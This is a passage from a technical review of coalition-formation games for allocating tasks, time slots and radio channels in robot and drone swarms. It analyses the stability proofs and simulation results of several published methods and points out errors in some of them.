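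If a leader breaks down, any of its followers could replace it, since they all have the same equipment, but the algorithm does not yet include a way to do this. Leaders also cannot call robots back when a new task appears. Pusalkar plans to add both abilities. For a new task, the leaders whose robots could do it would rank their followers by how much disruption moving them would cause. The ranking would start with the priority of the robot's present task, then consider whether the robot can interrupt it, whether other tasks depend on it, and how close the robot is to the new one. The leaders would agree on how many robots each must give up, and release those whose move would cause the least disruption first.

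This would give individual robots' circumstances some weight again without bringing the followers back into the negotiation.

### Dividing a drone swarm into clusters

Besides grouping robots by equipment, a large game can be made smaller by dividing the tasks as well, so that each part of the swarm plays a separate game. Yan, Bi and colleagues do this in *Collaborative Task Allocation for Large-Scale Heterogeneous AAV Swarm* (2025) for mixed swarms of autonomous aerial vehicles (AAVs) intended for civilian disaster relief.

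The method has two levels. First, a partly centralised step groups drones and tasks into clusters, using several measures of what the drones could contribute to the tasks. Then the drones in each cluster form coalitions by themselves. A drone may divide its resources among several tasks, so it can belong to more than one coalition, much like an LN-GRAPE-S leader with followers in many places. The drones compare options by marginal utility, and the search matches their resources to what the tasks still lack.

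Clustering can greatly reduce both comparisons and traffic. Suppose 1,000 drones and 200 tasks form ten equal clusters. Each drone then compares 20 tasks instead of 200. If the drones exchanged full records as in GRAPE, total traffic would fall by a factor of 100, for the same reason as in LeaderGRAPE-S.

Yan and colleagues prove that the adjustments within the game reach a Nash equilibrium, but an equilibrium in each cluster is not necessarily one for the whole swarm. One cluster may have a spare drone with a water tank while one is needed for a fire in the next cluster. The drone would gain by crossing over, but its game does not include that fire. The resulting loss depends on the clustering, which has to be good before any drone chooses. The clustering method of Martin and colleagues reduces this risk by repeatedly forming new clusters, so that a drone left over in one can be useful in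 another.

To keep the search from getting stuck in a poor assignment within a cluster, a drone sometimes leaves its coalition at random, even when it has no better one to join. In the two-robot example above, robot 1 might leave the camera task, and robot 2 could then take it, leaving only the gripper task for robot 1. Random exits can also lower utility, so the drones settle only if the exits eventually stop or the search undoes those that bring no improvement.

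Yan and colleagues report that in simulation the method greatly reduced the complexity of decisions while maintaining task utility and coalition efficiency. In *Heterogeneous AAV Logistics Task Allocation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) credit it with improving scalability but class it with methods that use fixed rules based only on immediate gain. They argue that such methods tend to converge slowly, get stuck in local optima and adapt poorly when new orders keep arriving. Their comparisons use other rule-based methods, so it is unclear how far the criticism applies to a search with random exits.

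## Assigning time slots and radio channels in drone swarms

All the methods above need a working radio network, and a large swarm can easily overload one. Two drones that transmit on the same frequency at the same time can interfere with each other, so the swarm has to decide which drones transmit on which channel and when. Engineers can treat this as a coalition game too, where each coalition is the group of drones that share the capacity of one channel or time slot.

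### Five drones and two channels

Suppose channel 1 carries 30 megabits per second (Mbps), channel 2 carries 20, and the drones on a channel share it equally. All five drones start on channel 1 with 6 Mbps each. One moves to channel 2 and gets 20. The other four have 7.5 each, so another one moves and gets 10. All five drones then have 10 Mbps. A drone that switched would get 20/3 ≈ 6.7 on channel 2 or 30/4 = 7.5 on channel 1, so the partition is Nash stable.

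These preferences are anonymous and satisfy social inhibition. Because every drone on a channel gets the same share, the game also has a potential function, so the drones eventually stop switching channels, whatever order they move in.

Global utility is 50 Mbps whenever both channels are in use, so it is the same for this 3–2 split and a 4–1 split, in which one drone gets 20 Mbps and the others get 7.5 each. A designer who wants fairer shares can maximise the sum of the logarithms of the data rates, as *Distributed Learning Algorithms for Spectrum Sharing in Spatial Random Access Wireless Networks* (2015) does. That sum is 11.5 for the 3–2 split and 11.1 for the 4–1 split.

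*Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Trajectory Planning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) describes similar crowding among drones that connect to the same ground station. It assumes that neighbouring stations never use the same frequencies at the same time and leaves interference between them for future work.

### When distant coalitions reuse a channel

Channels are scarce, so a large swarm has to reuse each one in several places. Suppose a jammer blocks channel 2. Drones 1 and 2 work in the north, drones 4 and 5 work far to the south, and each pair uses channel 1 for its own traffic. Drone 3 is idle. The two pairs are separate coalitions, but each drone in one pair reduces the other pair's total data rate by 2 Mbps. Each pair therefore has 30 − 4 = 26 Mbps, or 13 per drone.

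If drone 3 joins the southern pair, the northern pair's capacity falls to 24 Mbps, and drones 1 and 2 get 12 Mbps each. Drone 1's utility changes even though its coalition is still {1, 2}. In a hedonic game, it would be indifferent between these two partitions, so this game is not strictly hedonic. It is a game in partition form, a broader model in which a player's payoff can also depend on the players outside its coalition. *Coalitional Games in Partition Form for Joint Spectrum Sensing and Access* (2012) applies this model to radio users.

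Redefining a coalition sometimes makes the game hedonic again. If all the drones on channel 1, both north and south, count as one coalition, drone 1's utility depends only on who is in its coalition. The preferences are then no longer anonymous, because a nearby drone interferes more than a distant one. This redefinition does not work when a coalition is a team working on one task, because two separate teams can share a channel.

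### Sharing slots with distant drones

Song and Guo (2025), in *Slot Allocation Protocol for UAV Swarm Ad Hoc Networks*, define a coalition as a set of drones that transmit at the same time. Their drones all use one frequency and take turns in a repeating cycle of time slots, a scheme called time-division multiple access (TDMA). The alternative is to let drones transmit whenever the channel seems free. As *A Curriculum-Learning-Assisted MAPPO-Based Algorithm for Dynamic Spectrum Access and Anti-Jamming* explains, that works badly in dense, fast-moving swarms, because signals from two drones out of range of each other can still collide at a receiver between them.

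In plain TDMA, each of 100 drones has the channel to itself for 1% of the time. Song and Guo let drones that don't interfere with each other pool their slots. If two distant drones form a coalition, both transmit in both slots, and each sends twice as much. In a coalition of $k$ drones, each member gets $k$ slots. As long as the members are far enough apart, drones therefore prefer larger coalitions, the opposite of social inhibition.

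Two drones may share slots if they are more than $d_C+d_I$ apart, where $d_C$ is the communication range and $d_I$ is the distance at which a signal fades to the level of the background noise. The two are added because a receiver may be up to $d_C$ closer to the other sender than its own sender is, and must still be more than $d_I$ from it. With Song and Guo's settings, both distances are 2,225 metres, so drones that share slots must be at least 4,451 metres apart.

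Earlier schemes mostly grouped neighbouring drones so they could coordinate, which left interference between groups. In Song and Guo's scheme, all drones that transmit in the same slot form one coalition, so the game is hedonic.

### The preference rule and the stability proof

Under Song and Guo's "join-and-leave rule", a drone moves to another coalition only if the move raises its own throughput, the total throughput of the coalition it joins, and global utility. Suppose a drone leaves its only partner to join a coalition of five. It goes from two slots to six, and its five new partners go from five slots each to six. Its old partner drops from two to one. Global utility rises by 4 + 5 − 1 = 8 slots.

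Song and Guo prove convergence from the third condition, which makes global utility a potential function. This argument is correct as long as the drones don't move enough to change which ones interfere with each other. But Song and Guo also claim in the proof that no drone hurts the other members of its old or new coalition. That is false in the example, where the drone's old partner loses a slot. If drones had to avoid such harm, none could leave a coalition whose members were successfully sharing slots.

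The first condition is enough on its own. Any two drones in a coalition each add one slot to the other's total, so the values are mutual, as in Bogomolnaia and Jackson's example. The potential $\Phi$ is the number of pairs of drones that share a coalition, and each move raises it by the number of slots the mover gains. Global utility rises by twice as much, because the mover's old and new partners together have a net gain equal to its own. A drone never joins a coalition with a member it would interfere with, because its transmissions there would fail.

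This also gives a practical limit on the number of moves. A hundred drones form 4,950 pairs, and every move raises $\Phi$ by at least one, so drones that start alone make at most 4,950 moves. Song and Guo's bound is the number of drones times the number of possible partitions, which for 100 drones has more than 100 digits. They suggest reducing the work with a history rule that keeps drones from joining or leaving the same coalition twice, but the potential guarantees convergence without this rule.

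### How the protocol works

One drone, the "network header", coordinates the others. The protocol repeats these steps:

1. Each drone broadcasts a list of the drones within two hops of it, where a hop is one direct radio link. From its neighbours' lists, it learns which drones are within three hops. It assumes that it can safely share slots with any drone further away.
2. The header broadcasts the current partition, and each member forwards it once.
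3. Each member applies the join-and-leave rule. If it finds a better coalition, it sends the header a request, which the other members forward.
4. The header deals with the requests in the order they arrive and broadcasts the new partition.

The drones keep sending data using the latest partition they have, without waiting for the moves to end. If a drone misses the header's broadcasts for three cycles, it can offer to become a header. When two headers meet, the one with the lower identification number takes over.

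Handling requests in order of arrival favours drones that are close to the header or have early slots. The published steps also do not check whether two drones asking to join a coalition are too close to each other. The header must not admit both in that case, even if each is far enough from every existing member.

For 100 drones, a cycle lasts half a second and has 5,000 slots of 100 microseconds. Each drone owns 40 data slots and ten control slots per cycle, so control messages take up a fifth of the time. At 20 Mbps, each drone can send 160 kilobits per second in its own data slots. The drones cannot pool their control slots. A swarm of 1,000 with the same number of slots per drone would therefore have a five-second cycle, and changes to the partition would take longer to reach every drone.

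### What the slot simulations measured

Song and Guo simulated 100 drones on a grid with 2 km between neighbours. The drones settled into 14 coalitions, the largest with ten members. On average, each drone could use 7.9 times as many slots as in plain TDMA. The gain ranged from three times for some drones to ten times for others, because the drones that chose first had filled the large coalitions. The average gain would be 6.3 times if plain TDMA needed no control slots.

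The average was also well above that of the Unifying Slot Assignment Protocol (USAP), an older method that reuses slots. Song and Guo attribute USAP's lower average to drones still choosing conflicting slots. The drones in the new scheme settled within about 100 iterations, and on grids of other sizes, the number of iterations grew in proportion to the number of drones.

A much better partition of this grid groups the drones by the remainder when column + 2 × row is divided by 5, with columns and rows numbered from 0 to 9. This gives five coalitions of 20. Any two drones in the same coalition are at least 4,472 metres apart, just over the limit. Every drone would get 20 slots instead of 7.9.

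The protocol would not allow those coalitions, because some of their members are only three hops apart. But under the three-hop rule, eight coalitions of 12 or 13 drones are still possible, for an average of 12.5. A stable partition can have a much lower average because improving it may require many drones to move together.

The count of 7.9 slots also assumes that a signal weaker than the noise does no harm. On this grid, a signal from a neighbour 2 km away is 24% stronger than the noise. A link can carry 20 Mbps only if the signal is at least as strong as the noise and interference combined, so interference equal to a quarter of the noise is enough to stop this link from carrying 20 Mbps. When a coalition of ten transmits, the other nine senders, if spread evenly over the grid, produce more than twice that much interference at a receiver near the middle. Many of the transmissions counted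 as successful would therefore fail unless the drones used a lower data rate. Checking pairs of drones is not enough to rule this out, because the interference from all the senders adds up.

In a second test, the drones flew in random directions at up to 5 metres per second for half an hour. One drone had nine slots after 80 seconds, dropped to its minimum at 480 seconds when its old coalition stopped working, and recovered within a few seconds. It later reached 17 slots. Network throughput was again higher than with TDMA or USAP. At 5 metres per second, a drone needs almost seven minutes to cover the 2 km between grid points, so the test provides little evidence about fast drones.

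### Choosing tasks while teams compete for spectrum

Song and Guo's drones only choose when to transmit, but in *Joint Task Assignment and Spectrum Allocation in Heterogeneous UAV Communication Networks* (2020), reconnaissance drones of different types choose tasks. The drones on each task form a team that needs bandwidth for its internal messages. A drone that changes teams can affect teams it never joins, because its new team may need bandwidth that they would otherwise use.

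The paper's algorithm forms teams and allocates bandwidth jointly. It divides the spectrum using a gradient projection method, which shifts bandwidth in the direction that raises utility fastest, then adjusts the shares to keep them within the limits. For example, if another megahertz would add 3 points of utility to one team and 1 point to another, the algorithm moves bandwidth from the second team to the first.

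The drones choose teams by the "coalition expected altruistic order", under which each drone tries to maximise the utility of the coalitions rather than its own. The paper proves that this makes the game an exact potential game, meaning that when a drone moves, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that drone's score. A stable partition therefore exists. In simulations, planning tasks and bandwidth jointly gave better results than planning them separately, and the altruistic order did better than both a selfish order and the "Pareto order", which forbids moves that harm other members. The advantage over the selfish order is expected if the simulations score the drones on the coalitions' utility, since only the altruistic drones try to raise it.

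*Task Allocation and Joint Spectrum Resource Planning for UAV Cluster* reports the same ranking of the three orders for a swarm with too few drones and too little spectrum to do all its tasks at once. It divides the mission into phases and treats the drones' assignments in each phase as a coalition. The phases run one after another, so the coalitions don't compete for spectrum or interfere with each other.

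### Selfish, harmless and altruistic moves

*Coalition Formation Game for Delay Reduction in Instantly Decodable Network Coding* (2019) contrasts the Pareto order with a utilitarian order, which compares the payoffs of whole coalitions. When coalitions interfere with each other, the result can depend on which coalitions a drone includes in the comparison. Suppose a drone could raise its own utility from 3 to 5 by leaving team A for team B. The others in A would be unaffected, and those in B would gain 1 in total, but B would need more bandwidth, and team C would lose 4 as a result. The move would raise the total utility of A and B by 3 but lower the total across all three teams by 1.

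| Rule | What the drone considers | Change it sees | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | itself | +2 | move |
| Pareto order | itself, unless someone in A or B loses | +2 | move |
| Altruistic towards A and B | everyone in A and B | +3 | move |
| Altruistic towards all | everyone in A, B and C | −1 | stay |

The drone's move would lower global utility by 1, and only the last rule prevents it. Under the Pareto order, every move raises global utility if coalitions don't affect each other, but here team C has no veto.

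Lu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Task-Driven Multi-UAV Coalition Formation Mechanism*, give an explicit formula for altruism towards the coalitions directly involved. A drone $j$ scores a coalition $C$ as

$$u_j(C)+\sum_{g\in C\setminus\{j\}}\big[u_g(C)-u_g(C\setminus\{j\})\big],$$

which is its own utility plus the effect of its presence on each partner. They divide a coalition's value $V(C)$ by the Shapley value, which pays each member its average contribution over all the orders in which the members could have joined. But the members' shares always add up to $V(C)$, so the score simplifies to

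$$V(C)-V(C\setminus\{j\}),$$

the drone's marginal contribution. The Shapley value affects what each drone earns but not where it goes. Drones with one owner could therefore skip it, which would save them from evaluating every possible subset of a coalition.

In Lu and colleagues' model, a task's value depends only on the drones working on it, so the sum of the coalitions' values is a potential. If coalitions competed for spectrum, the score would leave out other coalitions' losses, and the sum might no longer be a potential.

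### Three drones that never settle

A small example shows what can go wrong. Three drones share two channels, and each drone sends data to its own receiver on the ground. Drone 1 flies close to drone 2's receiver, drone 2 close to drone 3's, and drone 3 close to drone 1's. A drone gets 0 points if the drone flying near its receiver is on the same channel, and 1 point otherwise.

Suppose drones 1 and 2 are on channel 1 and drone 3 is on channel 2. Drone 1 disrupts drone 2, which moves to channel 2 and disrupts drone 3. Drone 3 then moves to channel 1 and disrupts drone 1, which moves to channel 2 and disrupts drone 2 again. This can go on forever, and no Nash stable partition exists, because some drone always gains by switching. Milchtaich's theorem says that profitable moves must end when there are only two options, but it does not apply here because each drone's payoff depends on which other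 drones share its channel.

This happens because the interference goes only one way. *Spatial Spectrum Access Game* (2014) proves that, for several common ways of sharing a channel, the game between selfish users has a potential if all interference is mutual. In the simplest case, each drone minimises the total interference it receives, and any two drones interfere with each other equally. Any two drones then value each other equally, so Bogomolnaia and Jackson's potential applies directly.

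The Pareto order would not necessarily stop the chase. Suppose each of the three drones chooses between two teams of its own, one on each channel, and its moves do not affect its teammates. The drone it disrupts is then never in the team it leaves or joins. No move in the cycle harms either team, so the Pareto order allows every move, and so does altruism towards those two teams.

A drone that counted the effect of its move on every drone would stay where it was, because it would gain 1 point and another drone would lose 1. Global utility would stay at 2, the most these drones can achieve. Under this rule, the change in a drone's score always equals the change in global utility, so global utility is a potential even when interference is one-sided. Extending the Pareto veto to every affected drone would also make global utility rise with each move, but one drone's small loss could then block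 a large gain for the swarm.

### What each drone needs to know

A drone usually interferes only with others nearby, so it doesn't always need information about the whole swarm. *Opportunistic Spectrum Access in Cognitive Radio Networks* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2011) uses this in a game for cognitive radios, devices that borrow licensed channels when the owners aren't using them. Each user's payoff is its own throughput plus its neighbours'. When a user changes channel, only its own throughput and its neighbours' can change, so its payoff changes by the same amount as the throughput of the whole network. Network throughput is therefore an exact potential for the game.

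Xu and colleagues also propose a simpler rule, in which each user minimises the number of neighbours on its channel. Neighbour relations are mutual in their model, so the number of conflicting pairs falls whenever a user switches to a channel with fewer neighbours. A user only needs to know which channels its neighbours are on.

A drone that also counts its neighbours' throughput needs more information. Suppose each drone transmits in a random half of the slots and succeeds when no neighbour on its channel transmits. With $s$ such neighbours, it succeeds in a fraction $0.5^{\,s+1}$ of the slots. Drone X can join one of two channels and has one neighbour on each. Drone Y, its neighbour on the first channel, has no competitors yet, while drone Z, its neighbour on the second, already has two. X would have one competitor and succeed in 25% of the slots on either channel, so the simpler rule ranks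 the channels equally. But joining the first would cut Y's success rate from 50% to 25%, while joining the second would cut Z's only from 12.5% to 6.25%. X should therefore join Z's channel, but to know this it needs to learn about Z's competitors, which may be out of X's range.

Neither rule guarantees the best assignment, because other assignments may be stable too. Xu and colleagues therefore add a learning procedure in which users sometimes pick a worse channel at random, which lets the network escape stable but poor assignments. With suitable settings, the network reaches the best assignment with a probability as close to 1 as the designer wants.

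Several other papers make users account for the interference they cause. *Distributed Learning Algorithms for Spectrum Sharing in Spatial Random Access Wireless Networks* subtracts this interference from each user's score, and *Coalition Formation Game for Cooperative Cognitive Radio Using Gibbs Sampling* (2014) obtains a potential from "repercussion utilities". Chen, Xu and colleagues let drones choose a channel and a time slot together, and prove that minimising weighted interference is an exact potential game. Su, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Anti-Jamming for UAV Networks*, apply local altruism to drones that face jamming as well as interference from each other. The game still has a potential if the jammer doesn't react to the drones, because the jammer only makes some channels worse for some drones.

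When all the teams divide one pool of bandwidth, as they may in the joint task and spectrum problem, a drone needs more than local information because its move to another team can change the share of a team on the other side of the swarm. To account for everyone affected, a drone comparing 20 tasks would have to calculate 20 divisions of the spectrum, each based on the needs of every team.

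## Drones that serve several tasks at once

In almost all the games so far, each drone or robot belongs to one coalition at a time. That suits a robot holding one end of a beam, but not a delivery drone that can drop part of its cargo at one site and the rest at another. *Overlapping Coalition Formation for Resource Allocation in Post-Disaster Rescue UAV Swarms* (2025) explains that under this rule, tasks wait for drones committed elsewhere when there are many tasks, and drones carry unused equipment when there are few. Some equipment can also serve two tasks at the same moment. Liao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-centric overlapping coalition formation for micro air vehicle swarm*, give the example of a drone that collects sensor data for one task while relaying messages for another.

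### Two drones and three deliveries

Suppose drone A can carry 30 kg and drone B can carry 10 kg, and three customers need 20, 15 and 5 kg. The drones can serve all three:

| Delivery | Needs | From A | From B | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 kg | 20 kg | – | {A} |
| 2 | 15 kg | 10 kg | 5 kg | {A, B} |
| 3 | 5 kg | – | 5 kg | {B} |

A partition cannot represent this plan, because A and B each appear in two coalitions. If each drone could join only one coalition, the two drones could complete at most two deliveries and would leave at least 15 kg of their capacity unused. A single coalition could serve all three customers in turn, as in the scheme of Saad and colleagues, but then both drones would fly to every customer. The drones could also replay an ordinary hedonic game after each delivery, but they would plan only one stop ahead, and a drone might choose a first stop that makes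 it miss the deadline at the second.

In an overlapping coalition game, each drone $n$ decides how much, $a_{n,m}\ge 0$, to give to each task $m$. The coalition for task $m$ is the set of drones that give it something:

$$S_m=\{\,n : a_{n,m}>0\,\}.$$

If the drones cannot reload, the amounts that a drone gives to all its tasks must add up to no more than it carries.

This freedom makes the search much larger. If each drone must choose a single task or the void task, the example has $4^2=16$ assignments. If the drones can split their cargo into 5 kg units, A has 84 ways to load and B has 10, which makes 840 combinations, not counting the order of the stops. *Solving Overlapping Coalition Structure Generation in Task-Based Settings* treats the search for the best set of overlapping coalitions as a computational problem of its own, in which agents have finite resources and respond only to tasks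 that interest them.

The game is also no longer strictly hedonic. As *Overlapping Coalition Formation Games for Emerging Communication Networks* (2015) explains, each player collects payoffs from all the coalitions it joins, so it has to rank combinations of coalitions. It often can't value each coalition separately. For example, if A visits customer 1 first, it reaches customer 2 later, which makes its place in the second coalition worth less.

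The harm from the one-coalition rule depends on the number of tasks relative to drones. Lu and colleagues keep the rule but assume at least as many drones as tasks. With 32 drones and 80 tasks, the rule would leave at least 48 tasks without a drone in each round.

### What the logistics game minimises

Zhou and colleagues designed their overlapping game for city deliveries and pickups that arrive during the mission. Each task has a weight in kilograms and a time window. Drones differ in speed, capacity and range, and can reload or unload at depots, so the limit applies to what a drone carries at any moment. The fleet tries to minimise $J=\sum_m C_m$, where the cost of task $m$ in the simulations is

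$$C_m = 100\,\max\!\Big(0,\;1-\frac{\text{payload on time}}{R_m}\Big)+10\,\tau_m+\sum_{n\in S_m} q_n(m).$$

Here $R_m$ is the payload the task needs. The delay $\tau_m$ is the time from when the window opens until the last drone arrives, divided by the planning horizon of 3,600 seconds, or 1 if that drone misses the deadline. The last term is the drones' flying cost. If a task needs 40 kg but gets 30 kg on time, and its last drone arrives six minutes after the window opens, the penalty is 25 points for the missing cargo and 1 point for the delay, plus the flying cost.

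The weights prioritize completed deliveries far above everything else. A drone that exceeds its maximum range incurs what Zhou and colleagues describe as a heavy penalty, which includes the value of the drone itself. But they scale flying costs so that $q_n(m)$ never exceeds 1, while an unserved task adds a penalty of at least 100. By this formula, losing a drone is penalized less than leaving 2% of one task's cargo behind. A separate filter keeps the drones within range by removing tasks they cannot reach.

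### What the drones learn and what they don't

In earlier overlapping games, drones chose tasks at random or by fixed rules. Zhou and colleagues argue that fixed rules tend to send several drones to the same attractive task, which then gets more cargo than it needs while others get too little. They replace the rules with a neural network trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The network is a transformer, which can handle a list of tasks of any length, so new orders don't require a new network.

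The network only selects which task a drone should consider next. A separate rule decides whether the drone changes its plan:

1. The drones take turns in a random order, which changes every round.
2. On its turn, a drone observes what each task still needs after counting the on-time cargo of all the other drones.
3. The network gives every task a probability, with zero for those the drone cannot reach within its range or before the deadline. The drone draws a task at random with these probabilities.
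4. If the task is not yet in its plan, the drone tries adding it. If the task is already there, the drone tries removing it.
5. The drone keeps the change only if it lowers the cost of the whole coalition structure.

Removing a task makes sense when, for example, a drone would arrive too late for its cargo to count, because its lateness would still raise the task's delay penalty.

The process stops after a set number of turns, or after a set number of consecutive turns without an improvement. The network is trained before the mission and does not change during it. A poor network would lead to worse plans or a longer search, but the fifth step would still prevent the fleet from cycling through the same plans.

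A "tabu list" of earlier coalition structures also forbids returning to them. While the tasks stay the same, this list does not affect convergence. Every accepted change lowers the cost, so the fifth step already rules out a return.

### Whose costs the proof counts

Zhou and colleagues prove convergence by showing that the game is an exact potential game. Let $c_i$ be drone $i$'s individual cost. In the proof, drone $n$ does not minimise $c_n$ alone. It minimises a broader cost $C_n$ that changes, when $n$ alters its plan, by

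$$\Delta C_n=\Delta c_n+\sum_{i\neq n}\Delta c_i .$$

The sum covers the drones in the coalition that $n$ leaves, in the one it joins, and in all the others. The potential is the total $\Phi=\sum_i c_i$, so $\Delta C_n=\Delta\Phi$.

The proof therefore depends on each drone counting the other drones' costs as well as its own. Because each drone's cost already includes everyone else's, the equality holds for any individual costs. If each drone counted only its own flying, the lowest-cost plan would be to stay at the depot, and the fleet would deliver nothing.

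The potential also needs a small correction. It sums costs over drones, whereas the fleet's objective sums them over tasks, so the potential omits the 100-point penalty for any task that no drone serves. Using $J$ itself as the potential avoids the problem. The changes must then end as long as cargo comes in fixed units, because the number of plans is then finite.

A drone can work out the change in $J$ without the whole fleet's data. Drones in this model don't wait for their partners before flying on, so a new plan affects only the tasks on the drone's old and new lists. The drone needs to know only what its partners bring to those tasks and when they arrive. The change in $J$ is again the marginal contribution, now added up over several coalitions.

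Zhou and colleagues state that the final plan is Nash stable, but this is less certain. Suppose one drone out of 32 could still improve the plan, and the network gives the right task a 5% probability. On average, that drone would draw the task once in 640 turns, and the search may stop before it does.

Adding and removing tasks one at a time can also prevent a drone from making a switch that would help even if no other drone changed its plan. Suppose a drone carrying 30 kg is the only one serving a 60 kg task, nobody serves a 30 kg task elsewhere, and the drone can reach only one of them in time. The penalty for missing cargo is 50 + 100 = 150 points. Switching to the smaller task would reduce it to 100. But removing the first task raises the penalty to 200, so the drone isn't allowed to do that first. If new tasks go at the end of its list, adding the smaller task first doesn't help either,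 because the drone would reach it too late.

### Tests with up to 32 drones

The simulations covered an area 10 km square, with heavy drones that carry 30 kg at 10 metres per second and light ones that carry 10 kg at 20 metres per second. Zhou and colleagues ran 1,000 random cases across four problem sizes, from 4 drones with 10 tasks to 32 drones with 80. They compared five methods: their own, an overlapping game with random choices, an overlapping game with fixed rules, a distributed genetic algorithm, and the contract net protocol, in which drones bid for tasks.

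The learned method had the lowest median cost at every size. With 32 drones and 80 tasks, its average cost was 39.76% lower than that of the second-best method, the game with fixed rules. The random game's cost was on average 8.67% lower than that of the contract net protocol.

In one run of the largest size, the learned method had a total penalty of 82.09 points, 33.92% lower than the fixed rules' 124.22. If these totals use the stated weights, leaving all 80 tasks unserved would add at least 8,000 points, so the average task must have received at least 99% of its cargo on time with the learned method and 98.4% with the fixed rules. Much of the reduction may therefore have come from earlier arrivals. The learned method also used fewer drones on many of the heavy tasks, because it sent heavy drones where the fixed rules tended to gather several light ones.

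In a smaller example with four drones, at least one of the printed speeds, positions or times must be wrong. A 60 kg pickup appears at 90 seconds with a deadline at 140 seconds, and Zhou and colleagues report that all four drones go there to meet the deadline. According to the printed positions, the heavy drone started about 4,400 metres away, but it could fly at most 1,400 metres by the deadline. The light drones could fly 2,800 metres, but the nearest started more than 3,800 metres away.

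None of the comparisons shows how much overlap itself helps, because no baseline is the same game with each drone limited to one coalition. *Overlapping Coalition Formation for Resource Allocation in Post-Disaster Rescue UAV Swarms* includes such a comparison for a different method, which combines reinforcement learning with tree search. Energy efficiency was more than 228% higher with overlap than without it, and task utility was up to 11.4% higher than with the best competing method.

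Zhou and colleagues also flew four palm-sized Crazyflie drones in a 4-by-4-metre space. New tasks appeared after 5 and 10 seconds, and the drones changed course as intended. A ground station ran the algorithm, tracked the drones with a motion-capture system and sent them their flight paths, so the flights did not test whether the drones could make decisions themselves.

The paper states that the method is fast enough for real-time decisions but gives no running times. Its estimate of the computing time grows with the number of turns and with the square of the number of tasks, because the transformer compares every task with every other. The estimate does not include calculating the new cost or show how many turns a larger fleet would need.

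The largest test had 32 drones, whereas Pusalkar and Adams simulated 10,000 robots. One round with 32 drones and 80 tasks requires about 200,000 comparisons between tasks. With 10,000 drones and 5,000 tasks, it would require 250 billion, or 1.2 million times as many. Splitting the work among the drones' own computers would help only partly, because the drones must take turns, each using the changes made by those before it. Even at ten milliseconds per turn, a round with 10,000 drones would take 100 seconds. Dividing the swarm into clusters first, as in *Collaborative Task Allocation for Large-Scale Heterogeneous AAV Swarm*, would give each drone fewer tasks to compare and fewer drones to wait for.

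### When one late drone delays several teams

Qi, Huang and colleagues had already proposed a sequential overlapping game for drones in 2022. A US patent on the method, *Unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV) task cooperation method based on overlapping coalition formation* (2023), separates resources that a task uses up, such as rescue supplies, from those that it doesn't, such as communication capacity. A drone has to divide the first kind among its tasks but can bring all of the second kind to each task in turn. A single switch can move supplies from one task to another, so a drone doesn't have to remove a task before adding a better one.

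The drones on a task share its utility in proportion to the resources they contribute. When a drone considers a switch, it adds up the changes in utility for itself, the members of the two coalitions involved, and its partners on other tasks. The patent calls this the "bilateral mutual benefit transfer" order and states that it makes the game an exact potential game, but gives no proof.

Delays make that claim harder to justify. All the drones on a task arrive at the same time, which is set by the last one able to get there. Suppose A meets B at task 1, and B then meets C at task 2. If A makes an extra stop first, B is late for both tasks and C has to wait, although A and C share no task. A's utility does not include C's loss, so A may make a switch that lowers global utility, as can happen with teams that compete for spectrum. Global utility then can't serve as the potential. The search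 still stops, because the algorithm limits the number of iterations.

In simulations with eight drones and five tasks, the overlapping game achieved higher total utility than a non-overlapping one and needed only a few more iterations. In tests with five tasks and a varying number of drones, the new order also did better than the selfish and Pareto orders.

Liao and colleagues object that the method of Qi and colleagues needs a stable network connecting the whole swarm. Zhou and colleagues also assume reliable communication. Liao and colleagues instead use a local auction. A drone that discovers a task announces it over a limited number of radio hops, and a coalition forms if the drones within reach have enough spare capability. This limits message traffic, but a drone just outside that range cannot help even if it has the missing tool.

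Liao and colleagues also mention a 2026 game by Zhou, Jia and colleagues (not the team behind the logistics paper) that uses partially overlapping coalitions to choose tasks and spectrum together. Overlap complicates the problem studied in *Joint Task Assignment and Spectrum Allocation in Heterogeneous UAV Communication Networks*, because a drone that works for two teams has to exchange messages with both. If one team gives up bandwidth to the other, the shared drone may receive its instructions late and delay both tasks.

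## When agents want company, care who their partners are, or do not know their payoffs

Most of the stability proofs so far depend on preferences that a designer chose to guarantee stability, but real teams don't always allow that choice. Lifting a beam takes two robots, some machines get in each other's way more than others, and a drone may not know how much power its partners have left. Robots from different organisations may also have an incentive to mislead each other.

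### Robots that always want company

Under social inhibition, a Nash stable partition always exists. The opposite condition, under which no robot ever prefers fewer co-workers on a task, might seem just as safe, because newcomers would be welcome everywhere. But it doesn't guarantee that a stable partition exists. Suppose three robots have these utilities:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
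| Robot 1 | 2 alone, 3 shared | 1 alone, 4 shared | 0 |
| Robot 2 | 0 | 2 alone, 3 shared | 1 alone, 4 shared |
| Robot 3 | 1 alone, 4 shared | 0 | 2 alone, 3 shared |

Robot 1 wants to be on task 2 if robot 2 is there, and on task 1 otherwise. Robot 2 wants task 3 if robot 3 is there, and task 2 otherwise. Robot 3 wants task 1 if robot 1 is there, and task 3 otherwise. No partition is Nash stable. If robot 1 is on task 1, robot 3 joins it, so robot 2 goes to task 2 and robot 1 leaves to join it. If robot 1 is on task 2 with robot 2, robot 3 goes to task 3 and robot 2 leaves to join it. If each robot starts alone on the task that is worth 2 to it, the robots soon repeat the same six moves forever. After the first move, only one robot wants to move at any time, so moving in random order doesn't help, although it does in Milchtaich's cycle.

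This game has no individually stable partition either, even though individual stability requires a group's consent before an agent can join. Darmann, Elkind and colleagues (2014) point out in *Group Activity Selection Problem* that when all agents want company, no group would object to a new member, so individual stability is the same as Nash stability.

This happens because robots on the same task gain different amounts from company. Sharing task 2 raises robot 1's utility by 3 but robot 2's by only 1. If every robot on a task gained the same amount from a newcomer, the potential function for robots that share a reward and subtract their own travel costs would apply, so the moves would end.

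Darmann and colleagues mostly study a simpler model, in which an agent either accepts or rejects each combination of an activity and a group size. If agents in this model have only minimum group sizes, a newcomer never drives anyone away. Idle agents then join one by one until no more want to, which takes at most $n$ moves for $n$ agents. (They may also all stay idle, as GRAPE's robots do when a task needs a minimum number of robots.)

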